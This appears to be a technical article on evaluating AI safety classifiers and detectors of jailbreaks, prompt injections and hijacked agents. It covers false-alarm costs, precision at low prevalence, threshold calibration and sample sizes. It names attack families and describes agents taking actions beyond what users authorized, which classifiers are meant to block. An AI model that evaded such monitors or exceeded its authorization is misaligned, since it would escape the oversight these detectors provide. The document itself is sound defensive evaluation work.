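cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − recall)

Always-flag costs 1 − π, because it has no misses and blocks everything harmless. Never-flag costs πλ. For 1,000 samples with the benchmark's prevalence, and using unrounded rates, the costs are:

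| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 2 | Cost if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 453 | 0 | 453 | 453 | 453 |
| Never flag | 0 | 547 | 547 | 1,094 | 2,735 |
| Qwen Guard | 208 | 88 | 296 | 384 | 647 |
| Nemotron Safety | 141 | 124 | 266 | 390 | 764 |
| ShieldGemma | 54 | 298 | 352 | 650 | 1,545 |
| PoliteGuard | 243 | 226 | 469 | 695 | 1,372 |

Nemotron Safety has the lowest weighted error when misses and false alarms count equally, and Qwen Guard has the lowest when a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm. When a miss counts five times as much, flagging every input gives a lower weighted error than any model in the benchmark.

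The crossover points follow from the likelihood ratios. Setting a detector's cost below always-flag's and rearranging gives

λ × π/(1 − π) × LR− < 1

and the condition for beating never-flag is

λ × π/(1 − π) × LR+ > 1

Qwen Guard has the lowest LR− of the fourteen models, 0.297, so it beats always-flag up to a higher λ than any other model, 1/(1.21 × 0.297), or about 2.8. ShieldGemma beats both trivial classifiers when λ is between 0.22 and 1.34. PoliteGuard beats both only when λ is between 0.76 and 0.93, so it is worth using only if a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm.

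This makes the recall-first argument hard to apply to the benchmark. An operator who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and who assumes the benchmark's 54.7% prevalence holds for their own traffic, should block everything. Few operators would accept that, presumably because most of their traffic is harmless or because blocking users hurts the operator more than the three-to-one ratio implies.

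The same formula gives the break-even value of λ for Qwen Guard's "controversial" answer. The odds that such a sample is unsafe are 1.21 × 0.95, or 1.15, so flagging it is better than passing it if λ is above 0.87. Harsh and colleagues' choice to flag these samples is therefore correct for this benchmark if a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm.

A cost comparison should also include the trivial classifiers, always-flag and never-flag. Hu calculates which of three language models has the lowest cost at different prevalences and values of λ. At a prevalence of 50% with λ = 10, it is Gemma-2-9B, but its average rates give a cost of 0.511, compared with 0.500 for always-flag. At a prevalence of 1%, it is OLMo-2-7B for every λ in the comparison, from 1 to 10, but never-flag would have a lower cost each time.

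Speaker recognition has a standard way to prevent this. In its evaluation plan, NIST (2024), the US standards institute, divides each system's weighted error rate by that of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is lower. A system that scores above 1 does worse than one that ignores its input. On that scale, Qwen Guard scores 0.65 at λ = 1 and 1.43 at λ = 5.

Medical researchers often can't agree on a single λ, so they compare tests over a range of values. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to read the resulting plots. These show each test's net benefit,

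net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients and t is the probability of disease at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. A t of 0.05 corresponds to λ = 19, and a t of 0.50 to λ = 1. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which covers screening for opioid misuse, uses that range and compares each classifier with treating everyone and treating no one. If the fourteen guards went through the same analysis at the benchmark's prevalence, flagging everything would have the highest net benefit for any t below about 0.26.

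Always-flag does this well only because more than half of the samples are unsafe. If 1% were unsafe and Qwen Guard had the same recall and FPR, it would do better than always-flag as long as a miss was less than about 333 times as bad as a false alarm.

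## What the score means when harm is rare

Most safety test sets contain a much larger share of harm than live traffic, so the precision measured on them does not carry over to deployment. Recall (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR) do carry over if the examples within each class stay the same. Together with the prevalence π in live traffic, they give the precision an operator can expect:

precision at π = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

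The detector from the first section has a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. On 100,000 messages it would do the following:

| Prevalence | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Precision of always-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 9,800 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 9,990 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

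The detector is equally good in all three rows, with an LR+ of 8, but at a prevalence of 0.1% a reviewer would have to read about 126 flagged messages to find one harmful one. When harm is this rare, the odds that a flag is correct are roughly π × LR+. For half the flags to be correct, LR+ would have to be about 1,000, which at a recall of 0.80 means an FPR of 0.08%.

Raising recall to 100%, so that the classifier catches all 100 harmful messages, would increase precision only from 0.008 to 0.010, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 0.016.

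### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The same problem arises in intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in system logs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The prevalence is then 2 in 100,000. If a detector had perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a recall of 0.7, 58% would be. But at an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

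He also argued that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms will soon ignore every alarm. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

Low prevalence also makes a missing alarm look very reliable. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 99.98% of the messages that the first section's detector lets through are harmless, but so are 99.9% of the messages let through by a classifier that never flags anything.

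### When recall and FPR carry over

The formula assumes that harmful messages get the same distribution of scores in live traffic as in the test set, and that the same is true of harmless messages. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) make this assumption explicit in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, where they hold the contents of each class fixed and vary only the prevalence.

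The calculation works well when that holds. Williams trained a classifier on simulated data and measured its precision-recall curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. He then predicted the curve for a set with a tenth as many positives, and the prediction closely matched the curve measured on that set. But both sets came from the same simulation, so the experiment tests the arithmetic, not whether real traffic resembles a test set.

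The assumption can fail in several ways. Attackers may change their methods after a detector goes live, which lowers recall. Harmless traffic may be easier to classify than the test set's harmless examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included OR-Bench, a collection with many harmless requests that look harmful, in their harmless test prompts and expected a much higher FPR on it than on typical user interactions. Prevalence and content can also change together, for example when one attacker sends thousands of copies of the same jailbreak. Recall during that campaign depends almost entirely on whether the detector catches that one prompt.

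### Rare attacks on AI agents

Abbasi and colleagues examined how much this matters for detectors of hijacked agents. They first audited eleven published evaluations, which they found through targeted searches rather than a systematic review. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples. None varied that share, and only four evaluations reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

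They then tested detectors on AgentDrift, whose 12,536 synthetic sessions cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. The test pool had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 negatives, of which 600 were benign and 225 were hard negatives. The detectors were:

- a logistic regression on ten features of the agent's behavior, such as the length of the session and how many different tools it used
- the same model with counts of how often the agent called each tool (the "combined" model)
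- a small recurrent network that reads the sequence of tool calls
- a word-frequency model that reads the full text
- a network that reads a numerical summary of each step, modeled on a published detector
- AlignmentCheck, run with two different language models

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data, and they never adjusted it on test data. The table below uses AlignmentCheck's built-in rule. They calculated precision from the measured recall and FPR with the formula above, and the last column follows from the same two rates.

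| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 17.5 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 12.2 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 3.2 |
| Word frequency | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 12.8 |
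| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 17.5 |
| Always flag | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 49 |

On the test pool, where half the sessions are hijacked, the combined model has a precision of about 0.80. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would fall to 0.076. Out of 1,000 sessions, it would send 203 to an analyst, and about 15 of those would be real hijacks. Its precision would be almost four times the chance level of 0.02, so the model has learned something, but few security teams would want to work through its alerts. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.004.

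This would not show up at the attack shares in the audit. With the same recall and false positive rate, the combined model's precision would be 0.44 on a test set with 16.5% attacks and 0.96 on one with 86.3%.

The word-frequency model is the exception in the table, but it relied on AgentDrift's template wording and failed on AgentDojo. The network that reads summaries of each step, which is not in the table, was also nearly perfect on AgentDrift. The word-frequency model's precision of 1.000 is based on zero false alarms among 825 negatives, but Abbasi and colleagues calculate that the data are compatible with a precision as low as 0.771.

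### How the negative mix changes precision

The combined model's FPR of 0.192 is an average over two very different groups. It flagged 11.8% of the benign sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Its precision at a 2% attack rate therefore depends on which harmless sessions an operator has:

| Harmless sessions | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All benign | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 5% hard negatives | 0.131 | 0.107 |
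| 27% hard negatives, as in the test pool | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| All hard negatives | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Abbasi and colleagues report the first, third and fourth rows. The second row is a weighted average, 0.95 × 0.118 + 0.05 × 0.387. Readers can calculate the same kind of average for their own traffic if a paper gives the FPR for each kind of negative.

Replacing the benign sessions with hard negatives lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the mix of negatives as on prevalence, but their numbers suggest that the mix matters somewhat less. Going from a 10% attack rate to 1% lowers the combined model's precision about eightfold, from 0.31 to 0.04, while the mix changes it threefold. The mix still matters too much to leave out, and adjusting for prevalence doesn't correct for it.

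The combined model flagged 21.8% of sessions in which someone tried and failed to hijack the agent. Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors to treat these sessions as negatives but left them out of the test pool. A security team might want these alerts, but under these labels they would count as false positives. If failed attempts are much more common than successful ones, how they are counted could change the reported precision considerably.

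### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

The same adjustment works for the whole precision-recall curve. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference prevalence π₀ and calculate the precision that each threshold would have if π₀ were the true prevalence. In terms of counts, they multiply the false positives by a weight:

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

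The first section's test set has a prevalence of 10%. To see what its results would mean at 2%, the weight is (0.10 × 0.98)/(0.02 × 0.90), or 5.44, so each false alarm counts as 5.44 false alarms. The next step is to multiply each gain in recall by the adjusted precision, exactly as for the ordinary AUPRC:

| Threshold | TP | FP | Weighted FP | Adjusted precision | Gain in recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
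| 0.9 | 40 | 9 | 49 | 0.449 | 0.40 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 490 | 0.140 | 0.40 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 360 | 1,960 | 0.046 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 4,900 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The products add up to a prevalence-weighted average precision of 0.24, down from an AUPRC of 0.55 at the original prevalence. The chance level is now π₀, or 0.02. For the combined model on AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues found 0.52 at a 10% attack rate, 0.23 at 2% and 0.16 at 1%.

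A more obvious method is to discard harmful examples until the test set has the right prevalence. With 825 negatives, a 2% attack rate would keep only about 17 of the 831 hijacked sessions, and the result would depend heavily on which 17. Abbasi and colleagues used this method in an earlier version of their study, and the confidence interval for the combined model at 2% was 2.46 times as wide as with weighting, which uses all 831.

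Repeating the random selection many times and averaging the results removes much of this noise. Siblini and colleagues compared the average of 1,000 such runs with their formula on credit-card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The two gave very similar values, so the formula can replace the repeated sampling.

Brabec and colleagues advise against building a test set to match the expected prevalence. The test set should instead contain enough examples of both classes to measure recall and FPR accurately, and the formula then gives the precision at the expected prevalence. They prove that if the margins of error for recall and FPR are each at most 10% of the measured value, the possible precisions at any given prevalence span at most 0.10. For a good detector, FPR is usually harder to measure this well than recall.

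They also show that a change in prevalence can reverse the ranking of two classifiers on F1 or AUPRC. This happens with two of the fourteen guard models in the previous section. At the benchmark's prevalence of 54.7%, Qwen Guard has an F1 of 0.76 and ShieldGemma 0.59. At 2%, with the same recall and FPR, Qwen Guard's F1 would be 0.07 and ShieldGemma's 0.12, because Qwen Guard's false alarms lower its F1 much more when harm is rare. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model on a balanced test set may therefore deploy the worse one.

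### What laboratories report about live traffic

The best evidence about deployment would come from deployment itself. Anthropic has published several figures from production, most of them flag rates. A flag rate is the share of all traffic that a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reported that a set of jailbreak classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system, with blocking turned off, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

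That figure sets a ceiling on the FPR, which can't be much more than 0.05% even if every flag was wrong. It also limits precision, because true flags cannot outnumber harmful queries:

precision ≤ π / flag rate

If 1 in 10,000 queries were harmful, at most 20% of the flags could be correct, and possibly none would be. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

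Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an improvement in the false-positive rate. That is reasonable if nearly all traffic is harmless, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of it. If harmful queries are also much rarer than flags, most flags must be false.

A low flag rate is no evidence of skill unless recall is also known, since a classifier that never flags anything has a flag rate of 0. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the newer system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. This is strong evidence of robustness, but it doesn't give the system's recall, because it is a rate of successful strategies per attempt, not the share of harmful queries that the system missed.

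A flag rate also depends on whether it is counted per query or per session. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The 0.05% figure is per query, so the two can't be compared directly. If a classifier flagged each query independently with a probability of 0.05%, about 5% of sessions with 100 queries would contain a flag. The Fable safeguards also cover more topics, including cybersecurity, and Anthropic deliberately made them strict.

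In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85% fewer biology-related interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) later reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Without the starting rates, a reader cannot calculate a false positive rate (FPR) from these reductions.

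Anthropic's explanation of the biology change also shows that what counts as a false positive depends on how a company defines what should be blocked. The classifier deliberately blocks dual-use research, such as virology, so blocking a legitimate virologist's request counts as correct. It also blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin, and Anthropic calls those false positives.

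### Reporting a range of prevalences

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives more to work with. Auto mode lets a coding agent act without asking the user for permission, while a classifier blocks dangerous actions. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reviews them. The full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic does not say how often such actions occur, but a reader can try several values:

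| Share of actions that are dangerous | Precision, first stage alone | Precision, full system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.17 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Uncertainty about recall matters much less here. The system missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and using that figure instead would raise the middle value from 0.17 to 0.19. Low precision may be acceptable in this case, because a wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. An analyst who must investigate every alert would need much higher precision.

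Operators often can't narrow the range much, because prevalence is hard to measure. They can label a random sample of traffic, but if 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. The people labeling the sample also face the base-rate problem. If they wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless messages as harmful, they produce about 50 false labels for each harmful message in the sample.

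Another approach is to solve the flag-rate formula for π:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the first section's detector has a flag rate of 10.07%, barely above its FPR of 10%. If its FPR on live traffic were 9.9%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of 0.24%. If it were 10.1%, the estimate would be negative. Estimating prevalence from the flag rate works only when the FPR is small compared with the prevalence, or when the operator knows the FPR very accurately.

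Prevalence also changes over time. Siblini and colleagues note that in some applications it can vary tenfold from one day to the next. Abbasi and colleagues used attack rates of 1% to 10% because the true rate was unknown, and the size of their test pool determined the lowest rate they could use.

Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against prevalence on a logarithmic scale, which shows where a detector stops being useful. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the lowest prevalence an operator expects as the worst case for precision. For a guard model, a table of precision at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% prevalence would be nearly as useful as a plot, provided it also gives the recall, the FPR and the mix of harmless examples used in the evaluation.

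## Fixing the threshold and ruling out luck

The precision figures in the previous section take a detector's recall and false-positive rate (FPR) as given. Both rates depend on the developer's choice of threshold and are estimated from a limited number of test examples. A detector can look good because the developer picked a threshold, a set of prompts or a random seed that happened to suit it.

### A high AUROC with almost no recall

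The AUROC is the average recall over all FPRs from 0 to 1. FPRs up to 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that catches nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything at higher FPRs has an AUROC of 0.99.

A classifier can also have a high AUROC but catch few attacks at a low FPR if the attacks score above most harmless prompts but below the top few percent. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with the jailbreak detector MTK on Llama-3. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on prompts from the SAA attack family, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR, it caught 1 of 500 SAA prompts, a recall of 0.002. If the scores of both classes had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant a recall of about 0.63.

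A low AUROC can also mislead. On Llama-2, a perplexity filter had a mean AUROC of 0.574 over twelve attack families, compared with 0.935 for MTK. But at the 1% setting, the filter caught more attacks on average, 17.1% compared with 12.5%, because it caught every SAA prompt and MTK caught none.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors of prompt injections, the planted instructions that can hijack an AI agent. Giving one detector, Sheltron, the user's request as an extra input raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%.

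Recall at a stated FPR shows these failures directly. Random guessing gives a recall equal to the FPR. The stated FPR should be one an operator can tolerate, which usually means 1% or lower when nearly all traffic is harmless.

### Five detectors, four models, twelve attack families

Tehabsim and colleagues measured recall this way for four detectors that use a language model's internal activity:

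- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients (the changes that training on it would make to the model) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe applies logistic regression to the activations of one layer.

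The fifth detector was a perplexity filter, which uses only the text. They ran all five with Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna on twelve attack families: SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN, nanoGCG, DrAttack, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, TAP and three versions of PAP.

They first set each threshold to give a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On the real user messages in ToxicChat, MTK's FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The FPRs of the probe, GradSafe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect's did on three.

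A threshold based on 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if chance were the only cause, the FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases, and most of the measured rates were higher. Thresholds based on equally small samples of ToxicChat also gave MTK a lower FPR on that dataset than the Dolly thresholds did, so the main cause of the high rates was the kind of prompt. For MTK and the probe, real users' messages scored higher than Dolly's tidy instructions, some of which were also in the detectors' reference data.

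The wrong threshold also makes recall look better. With the Dolly threshold, the linear probe on Llama-2 caught 95.4% of attacks, averaged over the families, but its FPR on ToxicChat was 19.8%. A threshold set on ToxicChat lowered the FPR to 4.0% and recall to 70.5%. Reporting the 95.4% recall alongside the intended 5% FPR would therefore overstate the probe's performance.

With thresholds set on ToxicChat, the results were as follows. Each range covers the four models, and each value is an average over the twelve families:

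| Detector | AUROC | Recall, 5% target | Recall, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 0.554–0.742 | 0.125–0.369 |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 0.350–0.697 | 0.178–0.220 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 0.085–0.529 | 0.008–0.268 |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 0.403–0.705 | 0.188–0.416 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.521–0.595 | 0.121–0.252 | 0.085–0.171 |

At the 1% target, the highest mean recall of any internal detector was 0.416, by the probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest mean AUROC on that model, 0.962, but its recall was 0.174. Tehabsim and colleagues caution against ranking the detectors by these numbers, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect and also had to adapt GradSafe on three of the four models.

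The averages also hide large gaps between families. These are some of MTK's results at the 5% target, with AUROC first and recall second:

| Model | SAA | Zulu | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 / 0.114 | 0.902 / 0.034 | 0.969 / 0.936 | 0.936 / 0.768 |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 / 0.002 | 0.975 / 0.752 | 0.984 / 0.956 | 0.956 / 0.828 |
| Mistral | 0.981 / 1.000 | 0.958 / 0.688 | 0.925 / 0.108 | 0.977 / 0.906 |
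| Vicuna | 0.850 / 0.026 | 0.866 / 0.108 | 0.961 / 0.744 | 0.939 / 0.726 |

On Llama-2, MTK had a slightly higher AUROC for SAA than for PAIR, but it caught only 11% of SAA prompts, compared with 77% of PAIR prompts. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one sizable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 0.20.

Some of these gaps depend on the reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful references with prompts in the style of SAA, its recall on SAA with Llama-3 rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while its mean recall on the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and mean recall on the other families from 0.472 to 0.095. A control replacement with ordinary harmful prompts had a much smaller effect.

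All of these attacks were published prompts, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. Recall against an attacker who knows the detector would probably be lower.

### Setting a threshold on separate data

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a fixed procedure:

1. Finish training and freeze the detector, including any prompt template.
2. Collect harmless examples that resemble live traffic, and remove any that also appear in the training or test data.
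3. Score them and set the threshold for the target FPR.
4. Run the test set once at that threshold, and report the measured FPR next to the target.

For the third step, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use a rule from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that gives guarantees for finite samples. With n harmless calibration examples, a new input gets the value

p = (1 + number of calibration examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

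and the detector flags it if p is at or below the target. With 2,000 examples and a 1% target, the detector flags an input only if at most 19 calibration examples score as high. If new harmless inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, the FPR is at most 1% on average over possible calibration sets.

The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 harmless examples and a 0.1% target at least 999. With fewer examples, the detector could never flag anything. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets its thresholds on about 100 harmless items. That is barely enough for a 1% target, because the threshold would be the highest score among them. The true FPR would exceed 2% about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

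Bista and colleagues measured this variation with a classifier that screens emails for phishing and spam. At a 1% target, its FPR averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for calibration sets of 100 emails, 0.3 for 500 and 0.2 for 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000 harmless examples.

A stricter guarantee covers the particular calibration set a developer has, not just the average over many. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that with m calibration examples and a target of q, the true FPR is at most

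q + √[ln(2/δ) / (2m)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and 1,000 examples, the added margin is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 18,400 examples. The bound is loose at low FPRs because it has to hold for every possible threshold at once, so counting false alarms on a fresh test set usually gives a tighter limit.

Coarse scores cause a different problem, because there may be no threshold near the target FPR. Bista and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the same emails, and it returned only 11 distinct scores. A threshold tuned for a 1% FPR on validation data had an FPR of 4.0% and a recall of 93.8% on the test set. The conformal rule chose a stricter threshold, with an FPR of 0.8% and a recall of 87.5%. GPT-4o returned 10 distinct scores, and the rule cut its recall from 88.7% to 56.4%.

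A threshold chosen for one training run may be useless for the next, because retraining can change the best threshold a lot. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same prompt-injection detector five times with different random seeds. The threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five versions performed about equally well at their own thresholds.

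No rule for choosing a threshold helps much if the calibration data differ from the data the classifier sees later. *SALLIE* (2026), which introduces a detector for attacks in text and images, chose thresholds that kept the FPR at or below 0.1% on validation data with more than 15,000 harmless inputs. On the test set, the FPR was 6% for text with one underlying model and 11% for images with another. PIShield, an earlier detector with thresholds chosen by the same criterion, flagged every harmless input in the test set. Its F1 was still 0.70, but a classifier that flags every input would get about 0.76.

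### How much tuning on the test set helps

A threshold chosen on the test set can score well by chance. Suppose a detector assigns random scores to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the developer picks the threshold with the highest Youden's J (recall minus FPR). The true J is 0 at every threshold, but the highest J measured on the test set averages 0.084 and is 0.18 or higher about 4% of the time. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the average falls to about 0.03. Tuning for F1 has another problem, described earlier, because the search can always pick a threshold that flags every prompt.

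*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the same bias in medicine by drawing many small samples from a large population. The best cutoff in the population was a score of 8, but in samples of 100 people it ranged from 2 to 21. Choosing the cutoff separately in each sample overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. When the researchers used the cutoff of 8 in every sample, the average recall matched the population's.

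Recall at a 1% FPR can be inflated even if the developer uses only the harmless test examples to set the threshold. With 100 harmless prompts, a measured FPR of 1% allows one false alarm, so the developer can set the threshold just above the second-highest score. On average, 2/101 of new harmless prompts would score higher than that, so the reported recall would correspond to a true FPR of about 2%.

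Liu set thresholds this way and acknowledges that it favors the detectors. The AgentDojo test in that study had 585 harmless tool outputs, which allows five false alarms. By the same arithmetic, the true FPR would average 6/586, or 1.02%, so the direct inflation is tiny. The detectors benefit more from having each threshold fitted to one benchmark's harmless outputs, an advantage they would not have in use.

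Tuning a separate threshold for every dataset gives a classifier more chances to score well by luck. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticize this practice, along with papers that don't disclose their thresholds at all. They use one threshold to evaluate their own detector on 16 datasets. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on held-out data at an FPR of 1% or less, but they seem to report results on the same data. That would make the results optimistic, but only slightly, because a single threshold covers all 12,111 samples.

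### How many harmless examples a claim needs

If a detector's true FPR is f, the probability that it flags none of n independent harmless prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest FPR that is still compatible with zero false alarms at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero false alarms among 100 prompts means only that the FPR is probably below 3%. A claim that it is below 1% needs about 300 prompts without a false alarm, and a claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000. The numbers rise quickly if the detector does flag something:

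| False alarms observed | Harmless prompts needed to show FPR below 1% | Needed to show FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

Many test sets are too small to confirm a low FPR. *susfactor paper*, a company's blog post, compares guard models using the 100 benign prompts from JailbreakBench. Each false alarm adds one percentage point to the FPR, and even zero false alarms would not show that the FPR is 1% or lower. The set is still large enough to expose a bad detector. WildGuard flagged 45% of the prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55% for its FPR.

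Abbasi and colleagues handle a zero correctly. Their word-frequency model flagged none of 825 negatives, and they report an FPR of at most 0.004 next to the 0.000. (The rule of three gives 0.0036. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.)

Measuring an FPR precisely takes more data than showing that it is low. If the true rate is 1%, estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 harmless prompts. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same relative precision takes about 96,000. Tehabsim and colleagues used 500 harmless prompts for each measurement, so an FPR of 0.6% meant three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.7%.

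Estimating recall precisely requires enough harmful examples in each family. One version of PAP had only 19 prompts, and MTK caught 13 of them on Llama-3. That is a recall of 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.85.

### Intervals, and examples that share a template

Simple formulas give confidence intervals for recall and FPR, but intervals for AUROC, AUPRC and F1 are harder to calculate. The usual solution is the bootstrap. It draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the metric's values across, say, 2,000 such sets. Drawing harmful and harmless examples separately keeps the prevalence constant.

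The bootstrap fails when a detector has no false alarms. Every resampled set also has none, so the interval for the FPR runs from 0 to 0. The rule of three gives a sensible upper limit instead.

A comparison of two detectors should use the same resampled examples for both each time. On AgentDrift, the combined model of Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879 (interval 0.862 to 0.895), and AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 had 0.856 (0.837 to 0.874). The interval for the difference, calculated on the same sessions, runs from 0.002 to 0.043 in favor of the combined model. It excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap, because some of the luck in the choice of sessions affects both detectors equally and cancels out in the difference.

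All of this assumes independent examples, and safety test sets often contain many variants of the same template. If a set of 300 harmless prompts consists of 10 templates with 30 variants each, and the detector treats all variants of a template alike, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/10 instead of 3/300. (The exact figure for ten is 26%.)

The remedy is to resample whole groups. AgentDojo has 2,686 sessions in the main test of Abbasi and colleagues, but many of them record agents at work on the same task. They therefore drew from 117 groups of sessions, each with the same task, and kept every group intact. How much this matters depends on how similar the sessions within a group are:

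effective sample size = n / [1 + (g − 1)ρ]

Here g is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 23 sessions per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the 2,686 sessions give about as much information as 840 independent ones.

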